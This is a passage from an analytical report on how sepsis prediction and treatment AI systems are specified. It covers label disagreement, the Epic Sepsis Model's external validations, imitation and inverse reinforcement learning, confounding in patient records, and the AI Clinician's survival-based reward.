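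Lopansri and colleagues used a different kappa, which assumes that chance agreement among three verdicts is one third, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the survey. Kappa between the attending physician and the expert panel was 0.58, which corresponds to the same verdict for about 72% of patients. Kappa between the discharge review and the panel was 0.79, or about 86%, but the panel had seen the discharge verdicts, so this is an upper bound. Agreement was much lower for infections of the lungs and airways, where kappa between early and later diagnoses averaged 0.24, against 0.70 for infections elsewhere.

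The study also found that 60% of the patients with SIRS received antibiotics, and its statistical models could not explain why. A plausible reason is that a doctor who thinks infection is unlikely may still prescribe antibiotics, because waiting could be fatal. A developer therefore can't assume that an order for antibiotics means the doctor believed the patient was infected.

### What disagreement does to labels

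If a developer asks one doctor to label case A, the answer depends almost entirely on which doctor they ask. If they ask all 94 and take the majority answer, the label is "no", by 48 votes to 46, and the system learns it as firmly as it learns "yes" for case E. Using the proportions of votes as the label would preserve the doubt, but few developers can ask 94 specialists about every patient. More often they extract labels from hospital records, inferring a diagnosis from what clinicians did.

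The Epic Sepsis Model shows how using clinicians' habits as the specification can go wrong. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model, described how Epic had labelled the training data in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals. It dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh pointed out that the model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had caught, at the time they caught them.

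Hospitals wanted warning of sepsis that their staff had not yet noticed. The label could not specify that, because a patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would probably appear in the training data as not having it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They used a stricter definition of sepsis and, as Singh explained, excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom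 clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

Singh and Epic had defined sepsis and its onset differently, so at least part of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 comes from the choice of label. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside evaluations of the model have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

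The lowest figure comes from Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They asked how much of the model's accuracy came from clinicians who already suspected sepsis. Among 77,582 hospital stays, sepsis occurred in 3,766. In 85% of those, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a sign of poor circulation) before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues scored the model at different cut-off points, and compared it with a simple model that used no information about clinicians' orders:

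| Predictions counted | AUC, Epic model | AUC, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before clinicians ordered any of the tests or treatments | 0.47 | 0.51 |

So the Epic model was no better than guessing until a clinician acted. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the study, suspected that some of the model's input data reflected clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The inputs did include antibiotics. But the simple model also got worse at the earlier cut-off, which suggests that part of the drop came from having less data about each patient. Epic replied that other organisations had used the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients.

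By then, Epic had rebuilt the model. Version 2, released in 2022, uses Sepsis-3 as its label, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. An Epic spokesperson quoted in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review) said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first version, and that sepsis still has no universally accepted definition.

The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUCs fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. False alarms are still a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that starts within the next 12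 hours. To catch 60% of cases, one hospital system would need to set its alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a threshold that works in one place may fail elsewhere. In August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Even the new label depends on clinicians' behaviour. To apply Sepsis-3 to records, Wong and colleagues counted an infection as "suspected" only if someone had ordered a culture and the patient had received at least two doses of antibiotics. An untreated patient with sepsis would therefore count as not having it, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. Alerts can also prompt the orders that make them look correct. Somewhat reassuringly, Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced.

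The timing of the sepsis label is doubtful too. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians, who read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that predicted this onset three hours ahead would still be four hours later than the average time these clinicians chose.

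### Copying what clinicians do

A system that recommends treatment can skip the diagnosis and learn directly from the treatments clinicians gave. In imitation learning, the developer supplies records of each patient's condition and treatment, and the system learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each condition.

The trouble starts when clinicians treat similar patients in different ways. Suppose that a set of patients look identical in the records. Half the doctors gave another 1,000 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The other half gave no more fluid and started noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Many systems learn by minimising the average squared error, which for a fluid dose x is:

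½(x − 1000)² + ½(x − 0)²

This is smallest at x = 500. By the same reasoning, the system recommends 0.05 micrograms of noradrenaline. No doctor in the records chose that combination. It may be harmless, since plenty of doctors combine the two treatments, but the records contain no evidence about how these patients fare on it. In other settings the average is obviously wrong. If half of all drivers swerve left around a tree and half swerve right, a system that averages their steering will drive into the tree.

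A developer can avoid the blend by having the system estimate how often clinicians choose each strategy and then pick one. But if it picks at random every hour, with even odds, the chance that a patient stays on one strategy for six hours is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. To prevent this switching, the system needs to take account of its earlier recommendations, which the AI Clinician did not do. If the system always picks the more popular strategy, a 51–49 split among doctors becomes a rule for every patient. Training it on one doctor's or one hospital's patients would make it more consistent, but imitation gives no grounds for deciding whose practice to copy.

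### Inferring what clinicians want

Perhaps the system should copy clinicians' goals rather than their actions. Two doctors who treat a patient differently may both want the patient to leave hospital alive with working kidneys, and a system given that goal could look for the best way to achieve it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer such goals from clinicians' behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it.

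If clinicians never made mistakes, their behaviour would at least narrow down their goals. But they do make mistakes, and a system that treats every mistake as intentional will learn to pursue the result. The system observes only the clinician's policy π, and from it has to infer two things together: the reward R, which represents what the clinician wants, and the planner p, which represents how the clinician turns wants into actions, including any biases and slips.

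Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that the policy cannot separate the two. Imagine a doctor who keeps giving fluid until the blood pressure reaches 65, even when the patient's lungs are filling up. At least three explanations fit everything the doctor does:

- The doctor wants to do exactly this, and does it perfectly. The reward is 1 for whatever action the doctor takes and 0 for any other.
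- The doctor wants the exact opposite and always picks the worst available action.
- The doctor wants nothing at all and acts from fixed habit.

More data won't help, because all three explanations predict the same action in every situation, including situations that have never come up.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't rule out these absurd accounts, although a scientist would normally reject them in favour of a simpler or more natural one. Their argument uses K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output, which is a standard measure of complexity.

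1. Take the true explanation, the pair (p, R). Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a few extra lines: K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines are enough to write any of the absurd explanations. "Reward the doctor for doing π", for example, needs little beyond π itself: K(absurd) ≤ K(π) + c₂.
3. Together these give K(absurd) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂.

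The constants depend on the programming language, not the doctor, so the absurd explanations are never much more complex than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which of the doctor's actions were mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information.

People routinely infer one another's goals despite this problem, by bringing assumptions of their own. A colleague watching the doctor would assume that nobody wants to flood a patient's lungs, and would attribute the extra fluid to inattention. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions, which they call normative, can solve the problem, but argue that the assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself.

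Fairly weak assumptions rule out many interpretations of doctors' behaviour. If the developer assumes that doctors usually do better than chance at getting what they want, this excludes both the perverse doctor and the indifferent one. Requiring the reward to depend only on what happens to the patient, and not on the doctor's actions, excludes "reward the doctor for doing π". These assumptions still leave real disputes unresolved, such as how much risk to the lungs is acceptable for a given gain in blood pressure.

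Rohin Shah and colleagues tried something similar in simple simulated worlds in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Their system learned the demonstrator's biases along with the reward, using modest assumptions such as near-rational behaviour. It did better than a system that assumed the wrong bias, but it needed an approximate planning method that reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

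Some medical cases could anchor the inference. Almost everyone agrees about case E, so a developer could state in advance that withholding antibiotics from that patient would be a mistake. Clinicians' written notes, from which some researchers now try to learn rewards, may supply further reasons. But anything the developer declares in this way is written specification, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary.

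### Written procedure and actual work

The actions discussed so far have been doctors' decisions, but the treatment a patient receives also depends on nurses, who, as Burton and colleagues noted, control the drip. Safety researchers distinguish "work-as-imagined", the job as procedures describe it, from "work-as-done", the job as people carry it out.

Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied how staff give intravenous infusions in a 20-bed intensive care unit in the English Midlands (*Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*). The unit wanted to know how autonomous technology could help with infusions. The team, which included staff from the Derby and Burton hospitals and a computer scientist from the University of York, held workshops and visits over about eight months. They broke the task into 38 linked functions and looked for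 where practice varied.

On paper, a doctor writes a full prescription, a nurse prepares the drug, a second nurse checks it, and the infusion starts. In practice:

- A doctor may give the order aloud in an emergency and write it down later. If an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse may continue it in the expectation of an order.
- A patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions with too few lines for all of them, and some drugs can't share a line. Nurses decide which goes first, and sometimes run a drug faster than normal to make room for the next.
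- A nurse may use an access point in poor condition, because delaying an urgent drug would be worse than risking an infection.
- The second nurse's check can be thorough, brief, late or missing, depending on the drug, the experience of the staff and how busy everyone is.

An autonomous pump that enforced the written procedure would stop any infusion that lacked a current prescription. If the drug were a vasopressor, the patient's blood pressure could collapse before anyone wrote one. A pump that copied the nurses would keep the drug running, but it might also learn to treat second checks as optional.

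Furniss and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether each variation was good or bad. They argue that people have to adapt where the hospital's demands conflict, as when one policy forbids nurses to leave their patient and another requires them to go and check a colleague's infusion. The study doesn't show how often each variation happened or how it affected patients, and the clinicians on the team were describing their own unit. It does give designers the nurses' reasons, which pump data lacks.

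### Telling error from knowledge

A designer who finds that clinicians differ needs to know whether to remove the variation or preserve it. Written cases are a good place to begin because every doctor sees the same information, which rules out differences in what they noticed at the bedside. If a doctor gives different answers to the same case a month apart, that part of the variation is probably noise. Rhee and colleagues showed each case only once, but they asked respondents to explain their answers. Of 172 explanations for answers other than severe sepsis or septic shock, only one showed a misunderstanding of the definition. In nearly half, the respondent said that the patient had an infection but that the organ dysfunction was absent or too mild to count. One respondent discounted case B's kidney trouble because it had resolved with fluids and antibiotics.

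That is mostly a disagreement about where to set a threshold. A hospital can settle it for its own software by stating how severe a kidney injury must be, and how long it must last, to count. The disagreement over case A is about whether there was any infection, which many respondents doubted. Nobody can be sure, and a written threshold won't resolve this, so the system should report the doubt.

Later information can help identify that kind of doubt. Lopansri and colleagues found a kappa of 0.68 between two doctors' opinions from early in the stay, and 0.62 between the attending physician's early opinion and the discharge review, which was done with test results available. The drop is small, so missing results explain only some of the disagreement in that study.

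When clinicians' actions vary, the designer can check what the variation depends on. In the Midlands unit, second checks were more thorough when the drug was dangerous or the nurse was new to it, which looks like knowledge that a pump should keep. They were less thorough when staff were busy. That may be a sensible way for a nurse to use limited time, but a pump doesn't have to divide its time between patients, so it has no reason to copy the shortcut.

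Worse outcomes after a departure from usual practice don't necessarily mean that the departure was an error. Clinicians often depart from usual practice because a patient is unusually ill, and such patients are more likely to do badly anyway. Randomised trials avoid this problem where they exist. ARISE FLUIDS found no clear difference in deaths between early vasopressors and more fluid, so a designer has little basis for treating doctors who prefer either one as wrong. A system could reasonably follow either strategy, provided that it doesn't average them and that the hospital knows which one the system follows.

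## What does the patient record leave out?

Clinicians often treat similar patients differently because of something that isn't in the record. A system that works from the record can't make the same distinction. This would be true even if every doctor agreed on the best treatment and could write it down in full.

### Two patients with the same record

Two patients with septic shock can look the same in the record but clearly different at the bedside. Suppose both have a MAP of 58 and the same age, weight, blood results and recorded fluid intake. The first has had a high fever for days and is dehydrated from losing water through sweat and breath, which no chart shows. This patient needs more fluid. The second has swollen legs and crackling lungs, and needs a vasopressor and no more fluid.

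Let s be a patient's true state and g(s) the record it produces. Let T(s) be the set of treatments that would be right for the patient, and let π be the system's rule, which can depend only on the record. Call the dry patient s₁ and the waterlogged one s₂.

1. The records are identical: g(s₁) = g(s₂) = o.
2. The rule therefore gives both patients the same treatment, π(o).
3. No treatment is right for both: T(s₁) and T(s₂) have nothing in common.
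4. So π(o) is wrong for at least one of them.

The argument holds however the rule works, so it applies to a neural network trained on millions of patients as well as to a rule written by hand. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a rule that gives fluid with probability p is right for the dry patient with probability p and for the waterlogged one with probability 1 − p.

Some researchers build this distinction into their models. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, treat the patient's true state as hidden and have their system estimate it from the whole history of measurements and treatments. This helps distinguish patients whose earlier histories differ. But they must assume that the estimate can stand in for the true state, and that assumption is false for these two patients.

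The third step is the easiest to avoid, because the rule could recommend something that suits both patients, such as "check the legs and lungs before giving more fluid". Once a nurse enters the finding, the records differ and the argument no longer applies. However, the developer has to know which finding to ask for, and someone needs time to examine the patient.

### Do doctors really use unrecorded information?

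In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) found a way to test this without knowing what the information is. They studied 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding from the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates the risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease.

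The team formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had used only those facts, swaps would improve the decisions about as often as they worsened them. Instead, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and only 2 improved them. The rest made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. So the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts. For example, they may have known whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score does not include and the hospital's record may not contain.

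The doctors were still less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients turned out to need admission, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A doctor can have information that a formula leaves out and still use the shared information less well than the formula does.

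The nine facts are also much less than a full record, so some of what the doctors knew may have been elsewhere in it. A sceptic could add that full records contain thousands of entries and no two are ever identical. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, answer this objection by relaxing the definition of "identical". They call a set S of records α-indistinguishable if, for every model f that the developer could feasibly use:

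|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

X is the record and Y is the outcome. When α is small, no available model's predictions vary with the patients' outcomes within the set. The records may differ in many ways, but none of the differences helps the model. For simple decision trees, more than 5,000 patient profiles fell into just seven such sets, and the doctors' decisions still added information. Likewise, the dry and waterlogged patients could have different postcodes and potassium levels without those differences helping the system tell them apart.

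### Missing findings and wrong results

Some facts are missing from one part of a record but present in another. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* reports that, at one academic health system, 39.8% of patients whose repeated readings showed high blood pressure had no coded diagnosis of it. The figure for diabetes was 5.2%. Software can recover these diagnoses from the readings, but it can't recover a sign such as swollen legs, or something the patient told a doctor, unless somebody wrote it down.

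Small errors can matter a great deal when deaths are rare. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared automatically extracted pneumonia cases with a carefully checked set. The automatic results were roughly right overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured death rate.

Records also contain results that a clinician would ignore. Habli and colleagues give the example of a wildly abnormal blood result that could come from a mistake in taking or processing the sample, or in transcribing the result. A doctor who sees the patient sitting up and chatting will probably repeat the test. A developer can program the system to discard extreme values, but the sickest patients have extreme values too, and the number alone may not be enough to tell an error from severe illness.

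Even a correct entry may not mean what it appears to. In one set of pneumonia records, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Staff had used 0 for "normal or not measured", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

### What a test order reveals

Doctors order tests for a reason, so knowing that a patient had a test is informative whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common tests, having had the test was associated with the patient's chance of being alive three years later, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The chance was usually lower for patients who had the test, but it was higher for tests common in routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

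Timing mattered as well. It was a better predictor than the result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved predictions. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am survived three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors mostly order blood tests at 4 am for patients they are worried about. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, so these figures don't show that timing would outweigh results in a full model.

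Patterns of testing can also be mistaken for biology. Researchers who saw blood sugar rise and fall over the day in intensive care records first attributed it to the body clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, at least part of the rhythm arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that severely ill surgical patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones, so a developer who excludes patients with sparse records will keep mostly sick ones.

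Developers therefore have to choose between two flawed ways of handling missing values. Filling each gap with an average discards the evidence of the doctor's suspicion, which may be the most useful information in the record. Using the gaps as data makes the system depend on hospital routine. Suppose a model has learned that patients without a urea test are at low risk, and the hospital then stops ordering the test to save money. The model may then predict a lower risk for patients who would have had the test, even though they are no healthier.

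### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

Doctors choose treatments partly for reasons they don't record, which makes it harder for a system to learn which treatments work. If an unrecorded reason also affects the outcome, it is a confounder, and the comparison between treated and untreated patients becomes misleading.

Among 1,000 hypothetical patients with identical records, 700 have too little body fluid and 300 have too much. Doctors can usually see the difference, so they give more fluid to 90% of the patients with too little and 10% of those with too much. We assume that chance decides who gets it within each group.

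| Patients | Given fluid | Of these, died | Not given fluid | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (700) | 630 | 63 (10%) | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| Waterlogged (300) | 30 | 15 (50%) | 270 | 81 (30%) |
| All (1,000) | 660 | 78 (12%) | 340 | 95 (28%) |

Fluid halves the death rate among dry patients but raises it from 30% to 50% among waterlogged ones. The system has only the bottom row, where fluid appears to cut the death rate from 28% to 12%, so it would recommend fluid for everyone and predict about 118 deaths. In fact 220 patients would die (70 dry and 150 waterlogged), compared with 173 under the doctors. Withholding fluid from everyone would lead to 230 deaths, so no rule based on this record can match the doctors.

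In this example, a treatment that harms some patients looks safe for all of them, but a useful treatment can also look harmful. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) used three large intensive care databases to estimate how mechanical ventilation affected deaths among the patients who received it. After they adjusted for age, sex, a standard severity score and physiological signs, ventilation appeared to increase deaths in all three databases. Ventilation does harm some patients, but the team argues that experts would strongly reject the idea that it harms ventilated patients on average, since doctors usually ventilate people who can't breathe adequately without it. A more likely explanation is that doctors could see how hard a patient was struggling to breathe, which the databases did not record. The same problem affects attempts to evaluate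 a treatment policy from old records.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a US project from the mid-1990s. Its goal was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

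Another system in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care, and the treatment there brought their death rate below average. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced the low death rate.

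The project aimed to estimate how likely a patient was to die without hospital treatment, but its data showed how often patients had died after whatever treatment they received. The deaths were recorded correctly, but a more accurate model would still have estimated the risk with treatment instead of the risk without it.

The team could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could find the weight for asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new readable model on 9,847 of the patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care.

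Nobody seems to have measured how much of the asthma effect came from intensive care. In AAAS's later *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors say only that intensive care was "probably" the explanation, and add that people with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster. Deleting asthma from the model may not fully remove the effect, because wheezing was another of its 46 inputs and could partly take asthma's place.

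### How developers cut up the record

Developers lose more information when they prepare records for training. Most sepsis systems that use reinforcement learning follow the AI Clinician in dividing each stay into four-hour blocks and combining the measurements within each block. Suppose one patient's mean arterial pressure falls steadily from 75 to 55 mmHg over four hours while another's rises from 55 to 75. Both average 65, so the two patients have the same value for that block in the training data.

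Sun and Tang tested how much the block length matters. They divided 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a public US database, into blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. For each length, they trained policies to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, with a reward if the patient survived. They trained two versions, which differed in how they estimated what clinicians would normally do. They then tested every policy on data divided at each of the four lengths, converting the doses to fit, so that no policy had an easier test.

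In the more stable version, policies learned from one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall. On a scale where 100 means every patient survived, they scored about 96 on the one-hour data. The eight-hour policy scored 93, slightly below the 94 for the clinicians' actual treatment. The four-hour policy scored 98, but that estimate was effectively based on only about 26 patients. On the four-hour data, all the policies scored between 94 and 95. The second version showed no consistent advantage for short blocks.

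The differences are small, their margins of error overlap, and all the scores are estimates from old records, so the study doesn't show that one-hour blocks would save lives. Sun and Tang also left out stays shorter than eight hours, and the learned policies often chose quite different doses from clinicians. Still, with the same patients and reward, the estimated quality of the policies varied with block length, which most earlier researchers had taken from previous studies. Choosing the block length is part of the specification, even though it looks like data cleaning. Shorter blocks also have a drawback, because a blood test that staff repeat every six hours leaves most one-hour blocks without a result.

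### Would richer data close the gap?

Much of what the system lacks may already be in clinicians' notes, and hospitals could record some of the rest with sensors. A bed that weighs the patient would detect much of the water lost through sweat and breath, a photograph could show swollen legs, and the waveform from a breathing monitor might show that a patient is struggling.

Recent studies of notes partly support this reply. Arno and Demeester (2025), in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records*, point out that symptoms which influence both treatment and outcome, such as cough or fever, may appear only in the text. But software usually converts a note into a long list of numbers before learning from it, and the symptom can get lost in the conversion. They had experts mark the relevant facts in the training notes, and the trained system did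 not need these marks. On simulated and partly simulated data, where they knew the right answer, this approach did better than methods that relied on the converted notes alone. On real records, the methods picked substantially different patients for treatment, and nobody knows which choice was best. The experts also could not mark facts that were missing from the notes.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) estimated the effect of intravenous fluid on readmission to intensive care in MIMIC-III. Adjusting for doctors' notes alone gave almost the same results as adjusting for the notes plus 40 coded variables, apparently because doctors mention the important coded facts in their notes. This is a good reason to use notes, but it doesn't show that they contain the doctor's otherwise unrecorded reasons, since both methods could lack the same fact and still agree.

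Clinicians also choose which parts of a patient's account to put in the notes. Recording the conversation would avoid this, but the system would then have to choose what matters. *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2025) tested four language models on rambling, emotional accounts like those patients give. The models were worst at separating medical facts from irrelevant detail. The test had only 20 cases and newer models have replaced all four, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

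Someone also has to decide what to record. Plečko and colleagues reason that anything unrecorded that influenced a doctor's decision must have been available to the doctor at the time. Asking the doctor to list every such influence is unlikely to work, so they propose showing the doctor two patients whose records match, one ventilated and one not, and asking why. The doctor then has to name something that isn't in the records. The comparison also works if the untreated patient looks sicker on paper. So far the team has tried this only in a partly simulated setting, with clinical notes standing in for the doctor's knowledge. Real doctors may give a tidy reason that wasn't the one they acted on.

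### What recording cannot fix

Better recording can capture facts that somebody already knows, such as the swollen legs, the blood thinners or the suspicion that a sample is faulty. It can also preserve the order of events within each four-hour block. One extra entry would be enough to distinguish the two patients with the same record.

But more detail makes comparable patients harder to find. Alur and colleagues split 2,893 patients into 669 groups using just the nine facts in the bleeding score, and most groups had only a handful of people. With a thousand facts, almost every patient would be in a separate group. The system could then tell the patient with too little fluid from the one with too much, but it would still have to work out which of the thousand facts matter for treatment.

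Some facts about a patient are unknown to everyone because finding out would be burdensome or risky. An urgent endoscopy would show where a patient is bleeding, but it is invasive, so doctors don't want to do one on everybody. What clinicians record also changes when it has consequences. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which paying for depression screening led to far more new diagnoses of depression. If nurses learn that entering "swollen legs" triggers an alert they must answer, some may enter it less often.

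A patient record cannot show what would have happened under a different treatment. Even complete records of every asthmatic patient in the pneumonia data would not show how many would have died at home, because doctors did not send them home. A randomised trial can provide this evidence when doctors are unsure, as they were about early vasopressors in ARISE FLUIDS. When doctors are confident that one option is dangerous, a trial would be unethical, so someone has to write the answer into the system by hand, as Caruana and colleagues suggest for asthma.

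## What happens when the intention is written as an outcome to maximise?

A developer who can't write down how to treat sepsis, and doesn't want to copy clinicians, can write down the result they want and have a computer search for the treatments most likely to produce it. The AI Clinician, which introduced the semantic gap to clinical AI, works this way. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) gave it one goal, that the patient should be alive 90 days after entering intensive care. They hoped it could learn good treatment even from records of mediocre treatment, because it would learn from what happened to patients rather than just repeat what doctors did.

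### How the AI Clinician works

Komorowski and colleagues developed the system on 17,083 intensive care stays at one Boston teaching hospital, taken from the MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 stays from elsewhere in the US. For each patient, they took up to 72 hours of records from around the onset of sepsis and divided them into four-hour steps. Each step has 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, blood results and fluid balance. They then used a clustering program to sort the steps into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a state, and the system gives the same advice for everyone in it.

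The advice combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, which makes 25 possible actions:

| Level | Fluid over four hours | Vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Up to 50 ml | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 ml | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 ml | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 ml | Over 0.45 |

The top fluid level has no upper limit, so 600 ml and 2 litres count as the same treatment.

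To connect treatments with survival, the team used a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with uncertain results. It has five parts:

- **S**, the states: the 750 groups, plus one for death and one for discharge.
- **A**, the 25 actions.
- **T(s′, s, a)**, the probability that a patient in state s who receives treatment a will be in state s′ four hours later.
- **R(s′)**, the reward for reaching s′: +100 if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and 0 at every step before that.
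- **γ**, the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Here it is 0.99.

The team estimated T by counting. If 100 patients in one state got a certain treatment and 40 of them moved to another particular state, the probability of that transition is 0.4. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system would recommend only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

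A policy π assigns an action to each state. The return is the total discounted reward that a patient collects:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Only the last reward differs from zero, so a survivor whose record lasts 18 steps has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected return. To find it, it calculates the value Q of each treatment in each state:

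Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum covers every state the patient might reach next, and taking the maximum over a′ means assuming the best treatment from then on. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

Suppose a dose of fluid takes a patient to a recovering state worth 80 points with probability 0.7, and to a worsening state worth 10 points with probability 0.3. The dose is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10), or about 58 points. If a vasopressor leads to the same two states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it is worth about 51, so the policy recommends fluid. Repeating this calculation backwards from death and discharge gives a value for the first dose, even though the only reward comes at the end.

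The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the second set of records were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised that to 30%. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that more patients would survive under the policy.

### What the score leaves out

Burton and colleagues find the semantic gap in this translation, where "treat and cure patient" becomes a search for high-scoring states. If p is the patient's chance of survival, the expected return, ignoring the discount, is:

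100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

Maximising the return therefore means maximising only p. A treatment with 81% survival scores 62 and one with 80% survival scores 60, so the system would choose the first even if it left many more survivors on permanent dialysis.

The model also doesn't account for how the patient reached their current state, except through the fluid balance. The reward does not discourage sudden dose changes, which Habli and colleagues warn could go against usual clinical practice. A developer could subtract points for large changes, but would then have to decide how much chance of survival to give up for steadier doses.

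The score also takes no account of what the patient wants. When preparing the data, Komorowski and colleagues addressed a related problem by excluding dying patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to maximise survival. The records did not always state this decision, so the team inferred it when a patient had received vasopressors, the drugs had stopped by the end of the data, and the patient died within the next 24 hours. This is a sensible way to clean training data, but a system at the bedside would keep recommending treatment for such a patient unless somebody told it that the goal had changed.

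Even survival needs a definition. In the Boston data, 11.3% of patients died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so roughly 1,300 left hospital alive and died before day 90. Each of these patients' outcomes is scored −100 under the 90-day definition, but would be scored +100 if the team had counted only deaths in hospital. The team did count only hospital deaths in the second set of records, because it had no 90-day outcomes.

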